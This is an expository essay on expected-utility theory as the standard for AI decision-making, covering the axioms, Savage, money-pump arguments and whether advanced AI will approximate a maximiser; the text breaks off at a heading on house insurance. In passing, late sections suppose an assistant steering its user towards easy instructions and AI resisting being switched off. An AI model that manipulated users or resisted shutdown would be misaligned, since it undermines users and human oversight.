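# Maximum expected utility as the standard for AI decisions, and how human choice departs from it

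## The rule: choose the act with the highest expected utility

Maximum expected utility (MEU) is a rule for choosing between acts whose results are uncertain. An agent (a person, firm or machine) lists the possible outcomes of each act and assigns each outcome a probability and a utility, which measures how much the agent wants that outcome. The agent multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility, adds up the products for each act, and chooses the act with the largest total. Economists and statisticians treat the rule as the standard account of rational choice, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers adopted it from them as their definition of a rational decision.

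The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, traces the idea to letters about gambling that Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged in 1654, in which the thing to maximise was money. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in 1738, partly because an extra coin matters less to someone who already has many. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern based the rule on a few conditions on preferences, called axioms. They argued that an agent that meets these axioms already chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Much of the later dispute over the rule is about the axioms, because people break them in regular ways and it is not obvious whether a machine should.

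### An umbrella in numbers

A traveller is packing and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. The example comes from *Simple Decisions*, a chapter of the 2022 textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* by Mykel Kochenderfer, Tim Wheeler and Kyle Wray. There are two acts and two kinds of weather, which makes four outcomes, with these utilities:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | −0.1 | 0.9 |
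| Leave it at home | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the forecast is for rain, and that rain forecasts are right 90% of the time. Then

EU(take) = 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

EU(leave) = 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8

and the traveller should take the umbrella. That is no surprise. But suppose the forecast is for sun, and that sun forecasts are right 80% of the time. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.7, and leaving it has 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. The traveller should still take it, although sun is four times as likely as rain. In sunshine the umbrella costs 0.1 of utility, and in rain it saves 0.9, so taking it wins whenever the chance of rain is above one in ten. With these numbers the forecast is useless to the traveller, since neither forecast would change the act.

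In general, for an act a with possible outcomes o,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given that the agent does a, U(o) is the utility of that outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The rule is to choose the act for which EU(a) is highest.

The words "given that the agent does a" make no difference in the umbrella example, because taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but they matter in other cases. Thoma imagines deciding whether to live on a boat for a year, with a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy, 20 if it is not, and 100 for staying at home. If the boat is as likely to be seaworthy as not, living on it has an expected utility of 110, which is better than staying at home. If choosing to live aboard somehow made the boat more likely to be seaworthy, its expected utility would be above 110. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey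 built a version of the theory around such conditional probabilities in 1965. Philosophers still disagree about whether "given" should refer to what the act causes or to what it is evidence for.

### Where the utilities come from

The probabilities in the umbrella example could come from weather records, but it is harder to see what could justify assigning a utility of 0.9 to one outcome and 1 to another. In *Rational Decisions*, a lecture from their AI course at Berkeley, Russell and Song ask how anyone knows that utilities exist, or that averaging them makes sense.

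An agent that averages utilities needs numbers that represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. Suppose one coin toss yields an outcome worth 0 or 40, and another yields an outcome worth 20 or 30. The averages are 20 and 25, so the second toss is better. Squaring all four numbers preserves their order but changes the averages to 800 and 650, which makes the first toss better.

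Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed measuring this with gambles. A gamble (or lottery) is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To place Bangkok between the other two, we can offer this person a gamble that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until they find the gamble exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. If a tiny chance of Cardiff had been enough, Bangkok would be hardly better than Amsterdam.

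The method also works for outcomes as bad as death. Russell and Song imagine a person for whom paying $50 is as bad as a one-in-a-million risk of instant death. If death has utility 0 and no change has utility 1, paying $50 has utility 0.999999.

All this assumes that the person values a gamble at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with conditions on the person's preferences.

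### The four axioms

A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, A ∼ B means that it is indifferent between them, and A ≿ B means that it either prefers A or is indifferent. [p, A; 1−p, B] is a gamble that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B may themselves be gambles.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two options. | A ≿ B or B ≿ A |
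| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in a circle. | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C |
| Continuity | Some mixture of a better and a worse option is exactly as good as an option between them. | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then [p, A; 1−p, C] ∼ B for some p between 0 and 1 |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was. | A ≿ B if and only if [p, A; 1−p, C] ≿ [p, B; 1−p, C], for any C and any p above 0 |

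In their AI textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* (third edition, 2023), David Poole and Alan Mackworth defend completeness on the practical grounds that an agent has to act, and by acting it prefers one outcome to another, whether it means to or not. This argument works if a preference is only a disposition to choose. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one thing is better than another, which makes the axiom much less obvious. For example, somebody asked to compare two more literate people in the world with two more people who reach the age of sixty, a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, might reasonably have no view. The common fallback, due to Jeffrey, is to require only that the missing preferences could be filled in without breaking the other axioms.

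For transitivity the usual defence is that an agent with circular preferences would pay, again and again, to end up where it started.

Continuity implies that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome is worth accepting for a modest gain. Many people would deny this when the outcome is death and the gain is $10. But they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a small chance of death, so their behavior fits the axiom better than their stated view does.

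The independence axiom has drawn most of the criticism. The argument for it is that a gamble between A and C never delivers both, so C cannot change the value of A in the way that having the right shoe makes the left one more valuable. Many people find this argument convincing in the abstract but then make choices that violate the axiom, most famously in the pair of choices that Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s.

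Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated independence, though they assumed it. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit versions of the axiom in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*. According to Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), theorists remained confused about its absence from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms until the economist Edmond Malinvaud showed in 1952 where they had assumed it. Norman Dalkey had explained this in 1949, but few people noticed. Von Neumann and Morgenstern grouped together all gambles that an agent finds equally good and then mixed the groups. That makes sense only if swapping a gamble for an equally good one never changes the value of the mixture, which is independence. They compared the step to weighing, where the mass of two joined objects stays the same when another object of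 equal mass replaces one of them. Experiments have firmly established this for masses, but Fishburn and Wakker point out that experiments on human choices between gambles have contradicted independence.

Textbooks list the axioms differently. Russell and Song give five, calling completeness "orderability" and independence "substitutability". Poole and Mackworth have six. Both lists include monotonicity, which means that if A is better than B, a larger chance of A is better than a smaller one. Poole and Mackworth also include decomposability, nicknamed "no fun in gambling", which means that a gamble whose prize is another gamble is worth the same as a single gamble with the same overall odds. Other authors assume this without listing it as an axiom.

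These are mostly differences of taste, but the exact wording can matter. The independence axiom in *Simple Decisions* requires only that if A ≻ B, the mixture with A is at least as good as the mixture with B. An agent choosing between gambles on Cardiff and Amsterdam could satisfy this axiom and the chapter's other three while preferring any chance of Cardiff to none and not caring how large the chance is. No utility function fits these preferences, because a half chance of Cardiff would have to be worth as much as Cardiff itself. Independence has to make the mixture with A strictly better, as the two-way version in the table does. Monotonicity then follows.

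A similar mistake can survive a computer check. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) states the axioms and the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which software verifies every step of a proof. Its continuity axiom covers every case where A ≿ B ≿ C and A ≻ C, and it requires that some mixture of A and C be strictly better than B. If B is A itself, some mixture of A with the worse option C must be better than A, which independence forbids. As written, the axioms therefore fit only an agent who is indifferent between all options. Limiting continuity to cases where A ≻ B ≻ C fixes this. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the axioms, but a person still has to check that the axioms are the ones the author intended.

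### The proof in outline

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. By completeness and transitivity the agent can rank them, so there is a best outcome, b, and a worst, w. (If the agent is indifferent even between these two, a utility of 0 for everything will do.)

Of two gambles between b and w, the agent prefers the one with the larger chance of b. Suppose one has a 0.7 chance of b and the other a 0.6 chance. They differ only in a slice of probability 0.1, where the first yields b and the second yields w. By independence, the agent can ignore the part they share, so it prefers the first. The same reasoning works for any two such gambles.

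For any outcome o, by continuity, there is a gamble [u, b; 1−u, w] exactly as good as o. Only one value of u works, because a higher value would make the gamble better than o and a lower one would make it worse. We define U(o), the utility of o, as this value of u, so U(b) = 1 and U(w) = 0.

Next take a gamble over many outcomes, which yields o₁ with probability p₁, o₂ with probability p₂, and so on up to oₙ. By independence the agent can take out o₁ and put in its equivalent gamble between b and w, and the whole will be neither better nor worse. The agent can do the same with o₂ and all the rest. What remains is a gamble in two stages, in which every path ends at b or at w. The total chance of ending at b is

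p₁ × U(o₁) + p₂ × U(o₂) + … + pₙ × U(oₙ)

and this is the expected utility of the original gamble. So every gamble, however complicated, is exactly as good as a certain chance of b, and that chance is its expected utility. Since a larger chance of b is always better, the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility.

In the holiday example, one measured indifference and the axioms are enough to settle choices the traveller has never been asked about. Consider a gamble with a 40% chance of Cardiff, a 40% chance of Bangkok and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. Its expected utility is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.7. A sure trip to Bangkok has a utility of 0.75, so the traveller should prefer it to the gamble.

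A result of this kind is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences that obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Anyone who rejects the rule for gambles with known odds must therefore reject at least one of the four axioms. Conversely, any agent that maximises the expected value of some utility function obeys all four.

The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything. Russell and Song's example is a lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe, which fits the rule but contains no utilities or probabilities. This leaves room for disagreement about what utilities are. On one view, which Thoma calls realist, they measure something in the agent's mind, such as the strength of a desire. On the constructivist view, they are only a convenient way of writing down preferences, and an agent who breaks the axioms has no utilities.

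### Why only the zero and the unit are free

The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends of the scale was arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5 instead, Bangkok is still three quarters of the way up, so it gets 4. Each new utility is four times the old one plus 1. Because the probabilities in a gamble add up to 1, every expected utility changes in the same way, so the order of the gambles stays the same. In general, U′ = mU + c describes the same preferences as U for any positive m and any c.

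No other change of scale preserves the agent's preferences. Once the two ends have their numbers, the agent's indifference points determine every number in between. A change that stretches some parts of the scale more than others, as squaring does, would misrepresent those points.

*Simple Decisions* compares utility to temperature, which people can measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It makes no sense to call 20°C twice as warm as 10°C, or to call one outcome twice as good as another. But it does make sense to compare gaps. The gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff on either scale.

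The axioms also give no way to compare one person's utilities with another's or to add them together. Two people may agree about every gamble over the three holidays even though one would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and the other thinks it only the best of three poor options. This is a problem for any machine that serves more than one person. Poole and Mackworth give the example of a medical diagnosis program, which might reflect the values of the patient, the doctor, the company that sold it or whoever pays the bill. Utility theory does not settle whose values it should reflect.

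### Savage's addition

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. That works in a casino, where the odds are known, but a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit has only weather records and her own judgement of how far to trust them. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Savage's agent has preferences over acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If these preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability function P over the states, and a utility function U, such that the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when Σ P(s) × U(f(s)) is greater than Σ P(s) × U(g(s)). U is also unique, except that its zero and unit can be chosen freely.

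People's preferences between bets reveal their beliefs. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads is more likely. Savage replaced independence with the sure-thing principle, under which an agent comparing two acts ignores any state in which both lead to the same outcome. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) credit him with the first complete derivation of this kind. A drawback, as Thoma notes, is that the agent must have preferences over acts that nobody could perform, such as one that brings great happiness even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

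### Normative and descriptive theories

Expected utility is a normative theory, meaning that it is about how people ought to choose, whereas a descriptive theory is about how they do choose. Experiments showing that people choose differently don't refute it in the way they would refute a descriptive theory, just as a survey of common mistakes in long division doesn't refute arithmetic. But economists also used expected utility to predict behaviour, for instance to explain why people buy insurance, and many of its predictions have failed.

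Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991), used those failures to argue for the rule. People find calculators useful because they are bad at mental arithmetic, and they would not want a calculator that copied their errors. Henrion and his colleagues argued that the biases of unaided judgement are likewise the reason to want a decision aid that does not share them. The comparison works where people would accept the correction once they saw it, but it is weaker where they consider the axiom and still stand by a choice that violates it, as some people do with independence.

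Thoma also distinguishes a standard for judging choices from a procedure for making them. The umbrella decision took one line of arithmetic for each act, but most real decisions have far too many outcomes for that. An agent who tried to work through them might do worse, judged by expected utility, than one who used a rule of thumb.

### How AI took up the rule

Von Neumann helped found modern decision theory and was a key figure in developing the computer, but AI did not inherit the rule from him directly. Some early diagnostic programs of the 1960s used probabilities and utilities. According to Henrion and colleagues, many researchers then lost interest because the calculations seemed hopelessly large and numbers seemed too limited to express human knowledge. For a time AI relied mainly on symbols and logic. Interest revived in the 1980s, when researchers had moved on from toy problems to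 medicine, business and aerospace, where they could not ignore uncertainty, and when network diagrams had made the probabilities more manageable. In 1992 Jon Doyle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the economic theory of rationality to become as important as mathematical logic for mechanising reasoning.

*Simple Decisions*, a chapter of *Algorithms for Decision Making*, introduces the rule as a definition of rationality, and the rest of the book uses it throughout. In *Planning with Uncertainty*, a chapter from the second edition of their textbook, Poole and Mackworth derive it from the axioms for an agent that acts once. They make three assumptions: the agent knows which acts are open to it, it can describe their effects with probabilities, and utilities express its preferences. *Making Simple Decisions*, a set of lecture slides on the standard textbook by Stuart Russell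 and Peter Norvig, justifies the rule differently. If the utility function matches the measure by which somebody will judge the agent, then maximising expected utility brings the highest average score over the situations the agent might face. This argument is simpler than the derivation from the axioms, but it assumes that the average is what matters, which a cautious person might dispute.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found no single definition of a rational agent in the field. Parkes and Wellman (2015) therefore overstated the agreement when they described the aim of the whole field, in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, as building a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call maximising expected utility with every act "perfect rationality", and they think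 it is out of reach in most environments. One alternative is bounded optimality, which means achieving as much expected utility as any agent could with the same computing resources. This limits what a machine can be expected to achieve but keeps expected utility as the standard.

The people a machine works for do not themselves choose by this rule. Poole and Mackworth accept that prospect theory, a descriptive theory by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, predicts human decisions better than expected utility does, but they keep expected utility for their artificial agents. They argue that a closer match to human choices does not make a theory the best one for a machine, although a machine that deals with people should take into account how people reason. The argument is sound, but it only answers an objection. The case for the rule still has to rest on the axioms and on whether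 an agent that breaks them does worse.

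## The money pump: does avoiding exploitation require expected utility?

The usual way to show that an agent does worse by breaking the axioms is to describe a money pump. This is a series of trades that the agent accepts one after another and that leaves it with what it had at the start and less money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tries to defend all four axioms in this way, beginning with a job candidate in 1955 who can have one of three contracts:

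| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title costs only $500 each time. But they prefer C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. They start with contract A. The dean offers to replace it with C for $20, then C with B for another $20, and then B with A for another $20. The candidate accepts every offer, and now has contract A again and $60 less. If their preferences stay the same, the dean can repeat this, and after 84 rounds the fees total $5,040, more than a year's salary.

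No utility function fits these preferences, since U(A) would have to be higher than U(B), U(B) higher than U(C), and U(C) higher than U(A).

### A candidate who looks ahead

A candidate who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid this loss by reasoning backwards. Once they hold B, they will pay to swap it for A, so accepting B means ending up with A and $60 less. They would rather have C and $20 less. They therefore accept the first offer and refuse the second, which leaves them with a contract they prefer to the one they started with.

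Gustafsson replies with a different set of offers. The dean first asks for $20 to go away. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer a free swap of A for B and, if they refuse that too, a free swap of A for C. The candidate would accept the last offer, so at the second offer they are choosing between B and C, and they would take B. At the start, they are therefore choosing between B and keeping A for $20. If they prefer A to B by more than $20, they pay. They could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but this time they lose money because they look ahead and see that they would accept the swap for B.

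The argument still makes several assumptions about the agent. It must be willing to pay something for whatever it prefers. It must also look ahead and expect to follow its own preferences later. At each step, it must consider only what it can still get, not what it planned or turned down earlier. Gustafsson calls this last assumption decision-tree separability, and most replies to money pumps reject it. He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would lead to a sure loss in any possible situation, however unlikely.

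These assumptions are enough to rule out circular preferences. The four axioms need more:

| Axiom | What the argument needs in addition |
|---|---|
| Completeness | A cautious rule for choosing when the agent cannot rank the options |
| Transitivity | Completeness, and a principle such as that making one of two equally good options slightly worse tips the balance |
| Independence | Completeness, transitivity, and the principle that making a prize worse makes the gamble worse |
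| Continuity | The other three axioms, and a looser idea of exploitation, because the loss is not certain |

Transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles of strict preference, because it also covers indifference. Someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, may be indifferent within each pair and still prefer three lumps to one. These preferences violate transitivity without forming such a cycle.

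### Paying not to be offered a million dollars

Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because it doesn't want to risk getting nothing. It also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because it might get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. Both preferences seem reasonable, but together they violate independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each.

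Gustafsson's argument shows how this agent can lose money. Suppose it owns a lottery ticket that has a two-in-three chance of surviving a first draw. If the ticket survives, a coin toss decides between $3 million and nothing, so the overall chance of $3 million is one in three. A dealer announces that if the ticket survives the draw, he will offer $1 million for it. The agent knows that it would accept, because it prefers a sure million to the toss. The ticket is now in effect a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which the agent likes less than a one-in-three chance of $3 million. It therefore pays the dealer, say, $100 not to make the offer. However the draw and the toss turn out, it has $100 less than if it had kept the ticket and turned the million down.

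An agent that maximised expected utility would have welcomed the dealer's offer. If, after the draw, it prefers the million to the toss, then before the draw it also prefers a chance of the million to the same chance of the toss.

The argument treats a two-stage gamble as equal to a single gamble with the same odds, an assumption Poole and Mackworth nickname "no fun in gambling". It also relies on separability, which requires an agent whose ticket has survived the draw to choose as if the draw had never happened. People who find the original preferences reasonable may doubt this requirement, because they cared about the risk of the whole gamble.

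The dealer's trick shows only that an agent that prefers A to B should not prefer the mixture with B to the mixture with A. The agent might still be indifferent between the mixtures, a possibility that *Simple Decisions* also leaves open in its version of the axiom. Gustafsson rules this out by making A slightly worse, but still better than B. An agent that was indifferent between the original mixtures will now prefer the mixture with B to the mixture with the worsened A, so the dealer can use the trick again.

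Gustafsson found no sure loss for an agent that breaks continuity. An agent that would not accept any risk of death to get a second candy bar would pay a penny to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion risk. By contrast, a person for whom losing $50 is as bad as a one-in-a-million risk of death would stop paying the penny at a risk of about one in five billion. It may be strange never to stop, but the agent does lower its risk of death each time it pays.

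### Options that an agent cannot rank

The full arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) illustrates incompleteness with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose the album's owner prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. If they still prefer neither, they have a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

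A dealer might try to exploit the gap. Someone who has the egg may trade it for the album, since they don't prefer the egg. They may then trade the album and a dollar for the egg, since they don't prefer the album to having the egg and a dollar less. They end up with the egg again and a dollar poorer, but their preferences didn't require them to make either trade.

Thornley proposes a rule that removes even the chance of such a loss: the agent never chooses an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. A person who gave up the egg would refuse to buy it back for a dollar. If the agent looks ahead and its strict preferences are transitive, the rule never makes it choose against its preferences. Suppose it turned down A to reach a choice between B and C. Because it looks ahead, it did this only if at least one of them was not worse than A. If the rule forbids B because B is worse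 than A, then C is not worse than A. The agent therefore can't prefer B to C, because by transitivity C would then be worse than A too.

Gustafsson has a pump that would compel a cautious agent to pay. It works on an agent that avoids a step if the step might end worse than the alternative and can't end better. The dealer makes up to four offers to the egg's owner, stopping as soon as they accept one:

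1. Pay $1 to keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 to keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, the owner might accept or refuse. At the third, they take the album, because refusing might leave them with the album and a dollar less, and could not get them anything they prefer to the album. At the second, they might pay $2, or refuse and then take the album at the third. So at the first offer they pay $1, because refusing might cost them $2 and could not get them anything better.

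Thornley's rule also defeats this pump. An owner who has refused to pay $1 will not pay $2, and one who has refused the album will not later accept the album minus a dollar. They can safely refuse the first offer and will end up with either the egg or the album without paying anything.

Gustafsson objects that an option the agent turned down earlier is a sunk cost. If the agent now prefers neither of the options that remain, it's hard to see why choosing one of them would be irrational. He may be right, but Thornley is asking what capable machines will do, and a machine can follow the rule whether or not rationality requires it. Following the rule never makes the machine act against its own preferences. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Petersen has since proposed a formal choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

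Designers may even want a machine to have preferential gaps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers an assistant that adds up its reward across all its tasks, and so has an incentive to steer its user towards instructions that are easy to satisfy. An assistant that ranks outcomes within each task, but has preferential gaps between outcomes of different tasks, has no such incentive.

Gaps in people's preferences are easy to miss. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the preference data used to align AI with human values generally come from forced choices. Someone who can't compare two answers has to pick one anyway, so the data show a preference they don't have.

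### Keeping to a plan

A candidate who decides at the start to refuse all of the dean's offers, and then does so, keeps contract A without paying anything. Philosophers call this resolute choice. The owner of the lottery ticket can do the same by planning to turn down the million. But if the ticket survives the draw, they have to refuse $1 million in favor of a coin toss they like less.

Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational, because an agent's preferences at the moment of choice already include everything it cares about. A defender might reply that making a plan changes the agent's preferences, so it now wants the toss. But then the agent has avoided the loss only by giving up its original preferences, which suggests that something was wrong with them. Or the plan might prevent the agent from accepting the million. In that case the agent had an extra option at the start, which was to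 bind itself in advance, and the dealer can look for a situation where this option is missing or not worth taking. The agent might also dislike having been exploited, but Gustafsson regards this as caring about a sunk cost.

These objections have less force for software. A person may be unable to bind themselves, but developers can write a program that chooses a whole plan at the start and carries it out. Such a program would not lose the $100, even if its refusal to take a million dollars seems unreasonable. But choosing the best plan is hard for a program with circular preferences, because it ranks each of the three contracts below one of the others. Keeping to a plan is therefore a better defence for agents that break independence than for agents with circular preferences.

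### Will advanced AI maximise expected utility?

Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that advanced AI would behave like an expected-utility maximiser, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the argument. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) sets it out in two premises. The first is that an agent that breaks any of the axioms can be led through a series of trades to a sure loss. The second is that an advanced AI will not be open to such losses, because so much effort will have gone into making it competent. The conclusion is that it will obey the axioms and so, by the representation theorem, act as if it were maximising expected utility.

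Thornley objects that people in AI safety often defend the first premise by citing theorems that don't support it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms with expected utility but doesn't involve losses. Only money-pump arguments connect the axioms with losses, and these arguments depend on assumptions that may be false.

Bales rejects the first premise because an AI can violate continuity without being easy to exploit. An AI that considered the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad would pay a fixed sum to reduce any chance of it, however small. But if a stranger promised infinite benefits for £100, the AI would still have to ask whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere, especially as the stranger might be lying.

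Bales also doubts that developers or competition will remove every weakness of this kind. To exploit an AI's preferences, somebody would have to know what they are and have the right goods to trade. Most exploitation in real life relies on lies, threats or better information, and obeying the axioms doesn't protect against those. Many companies facing fierce competition still let their boards decide by majority vote, even though this can give a board circular preferences when no member has them. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

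The possible loss, which is easiest to measure for beliefs, may also be small. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, and would lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives the largest sure loss for a predictor whose current forecast differs from the forecast it expects, on average, to make after seeing new evidence. For a yes-or-no question where the two probabilities differ by D, a predictor with limited liability can lose at most D/(1 + D) of its initial wealth. That is 20% if the probabilities are 50% and 75%, but only about 1% if they are one percentage point apart. Such small losses would matter more if an opponent could repeat the trick on many questions.

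Removing these weaknesses also has drawbacks. The effort could go into something more useful, such as a better understanding of financial markets. Exact maximisation may also take too much computation. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Camara (2022) showed that for a large class of utility functions an agent can't feasibly compute choices that obey the axioms. Bales adds that an AI with circular preferences might not want to build a successor without them. If the AI prefers C to A and its successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the first AI regards as a change for the worse.

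He still accepts a weaker claim, which is that the risk of exploitation will push advanced AI towards approximating an expected-utility maximiser, mostly in situations it often meets and where others are likely to exploit it. He also thinks that Thornley's objection may not matter for his purpose, which is to model how an AI behaves, not how it decides. He doesn't develop the point, but an agent that refuses any option worse than one it has already turned down may look to an observer much like an agent with complete preferences.

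Others expect the pressure to be stronger. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives two reasons. Agents that pay to trade in circles end up poorer, so competition may favour agents that behave like maximisers even if nobody designed them that way. Reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, also gives them an explicit objective by scoring their actions with a numerical reward.

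Both reasons have weaknesses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work by Laibson and Yariv (2007) on how competitive markets can protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility. Levine notes that an agent trained on a reward often doesn't pursue that reward once deployed, especially in unfamiliar surroundings. Reinforcement learning may well produce agents that pursue goals consistently, but that depends on how developers train them and does not follow from the money pump argument. The case for approximate maximisation is probably strongest for something like a trading agent, which repeatedly makes similar choices against opponents looking for mistakes.

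### Whether any behaviour maximises some utility function

Even if an advanced AI did maximise expected utility, knowing this might not help anyone predict what it would do. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Although it looks like the victim of a money pump, it may prefer a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, and be willing to pay for them. More generally, any agent, even one that does nothing, maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else.

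The claim becomes testable if we decide in advance what counts as an outcome. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses Afriat's theorem, under which choices from a set of budgets fit a utility function only if they pass a consistency test. Suppose apples cost $1 and bananas $2, and a shopper spends $5 on one apple and two bananas. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends $5 on two apples and one banana. Each week the other basket would have cost only $4. If more fruit is always better, each basket has to be better than the other, so no utility function over baskets alone fits both choices, though one that also depended on the week would.

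Money-pump arguments also need a restriction of this kind. The candidate could avoid the dean's trap by treating "contract A" and "contract A when I could have had it for free" as different outcomes. Gustafsson answers that two outcomes count as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. With this rule the argument still works, but it depends on a view about what it is rational to care about as well as on the structure of preferences.

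To predict how an AI will behave, we have to use knowledge of the system itself to narrow down its possible utility functions. Bales suggests studying current training methods, or assuming that an AI's utility function will be fairly simple. Some utility functions favour neither gathering resources nor resisting being switched off, so predicting that an AI will do either requires assumptions about its utility function.

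### From the axioms to the rule

If the money-pump arguments all succeed, an agent ought to obey the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that this doesn't imply that the agent ought to maximise expected utility. The theorem shows only that we can represent the agent's preferences as those of an expected utility maximiser. We can likewise represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, although it isn't one.

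Suppose Sherlock Holmes obeys the axioms and maximises expected utility. Now suppose his beliefs and desires are replaced by those of his enemy Moriarty, but his preferences between acts stay the same. The probabilities and utilities that the theorem derives from those preferences would also stay the same, although he would no longer be choosing by his own beliefs and desires. Or suppose Jones wants above all to drink a glass of fine whisky, but pours it down the sink. He still satisfies the axioms if all his choices match those of a puritan who maximises expected utility.

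We can get from the axioms to the rule of maximising expected utility only if we assume that the utilities in the theorem are the agent's real ones. Meacham and Weisberg think there is no good evidence for this, because real people break the axioms and nobody has studied the minds of beings who don't. Constructivists instead define an agent's utilities as whatever numbers the theorem assigns. But then every agent that has utilities already maximises expected utility, so telling it to do so is pointless.

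One response is to justify the rule without a representation theorem. In *Decision Theory Without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran starts with probabilities, utilities and the principle that an agent should prefer an act to any act it dominates, where dominating means roughly that it is never worse and sometimes better. He then adds conditions under which the agent should be indifferent between acts. This addresses Jones's mistake more directly, because it starts from Jones's own utilities.

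The gap matters for machines because their designers usually have particular utilities in mind. A machine that always chose the act with the lowest expected utility by its designers' standards would obey all four axioms and be immune to money pumps, since it would be maximising their utility function with the sign reversed.

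## Insuring a house: how a utility function expresses attitude to risk

The axioms allow an agent to want anything, and they also allow it to be bold or cautious. How cautious it is depends on the shape of its utility function, which is easiest to see when every outcome is a sum of money. The oldest example is a game that the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713. In a modern version, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected payoff is

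½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no limit. A player who maximised expected money would give everything they own for a single game, even though three times out of four they would win $4 or less.

Daniel Bernoulli wrote his 1738 paper on utility in response to his cousin Nicolas's game. The game takes its name from the St Petersburg academy, whose journal published the paper. He suggested that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who has twice as much money. This makes utility the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling of a person's money adds the same amount of utility, from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. Each extra toss still halves the chance and doubles the prize, but it no longer doubles the utility, so the expected utility is finite. A player with $400,000 and log utility would pay about $19.55 to play.

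### One policy on one house

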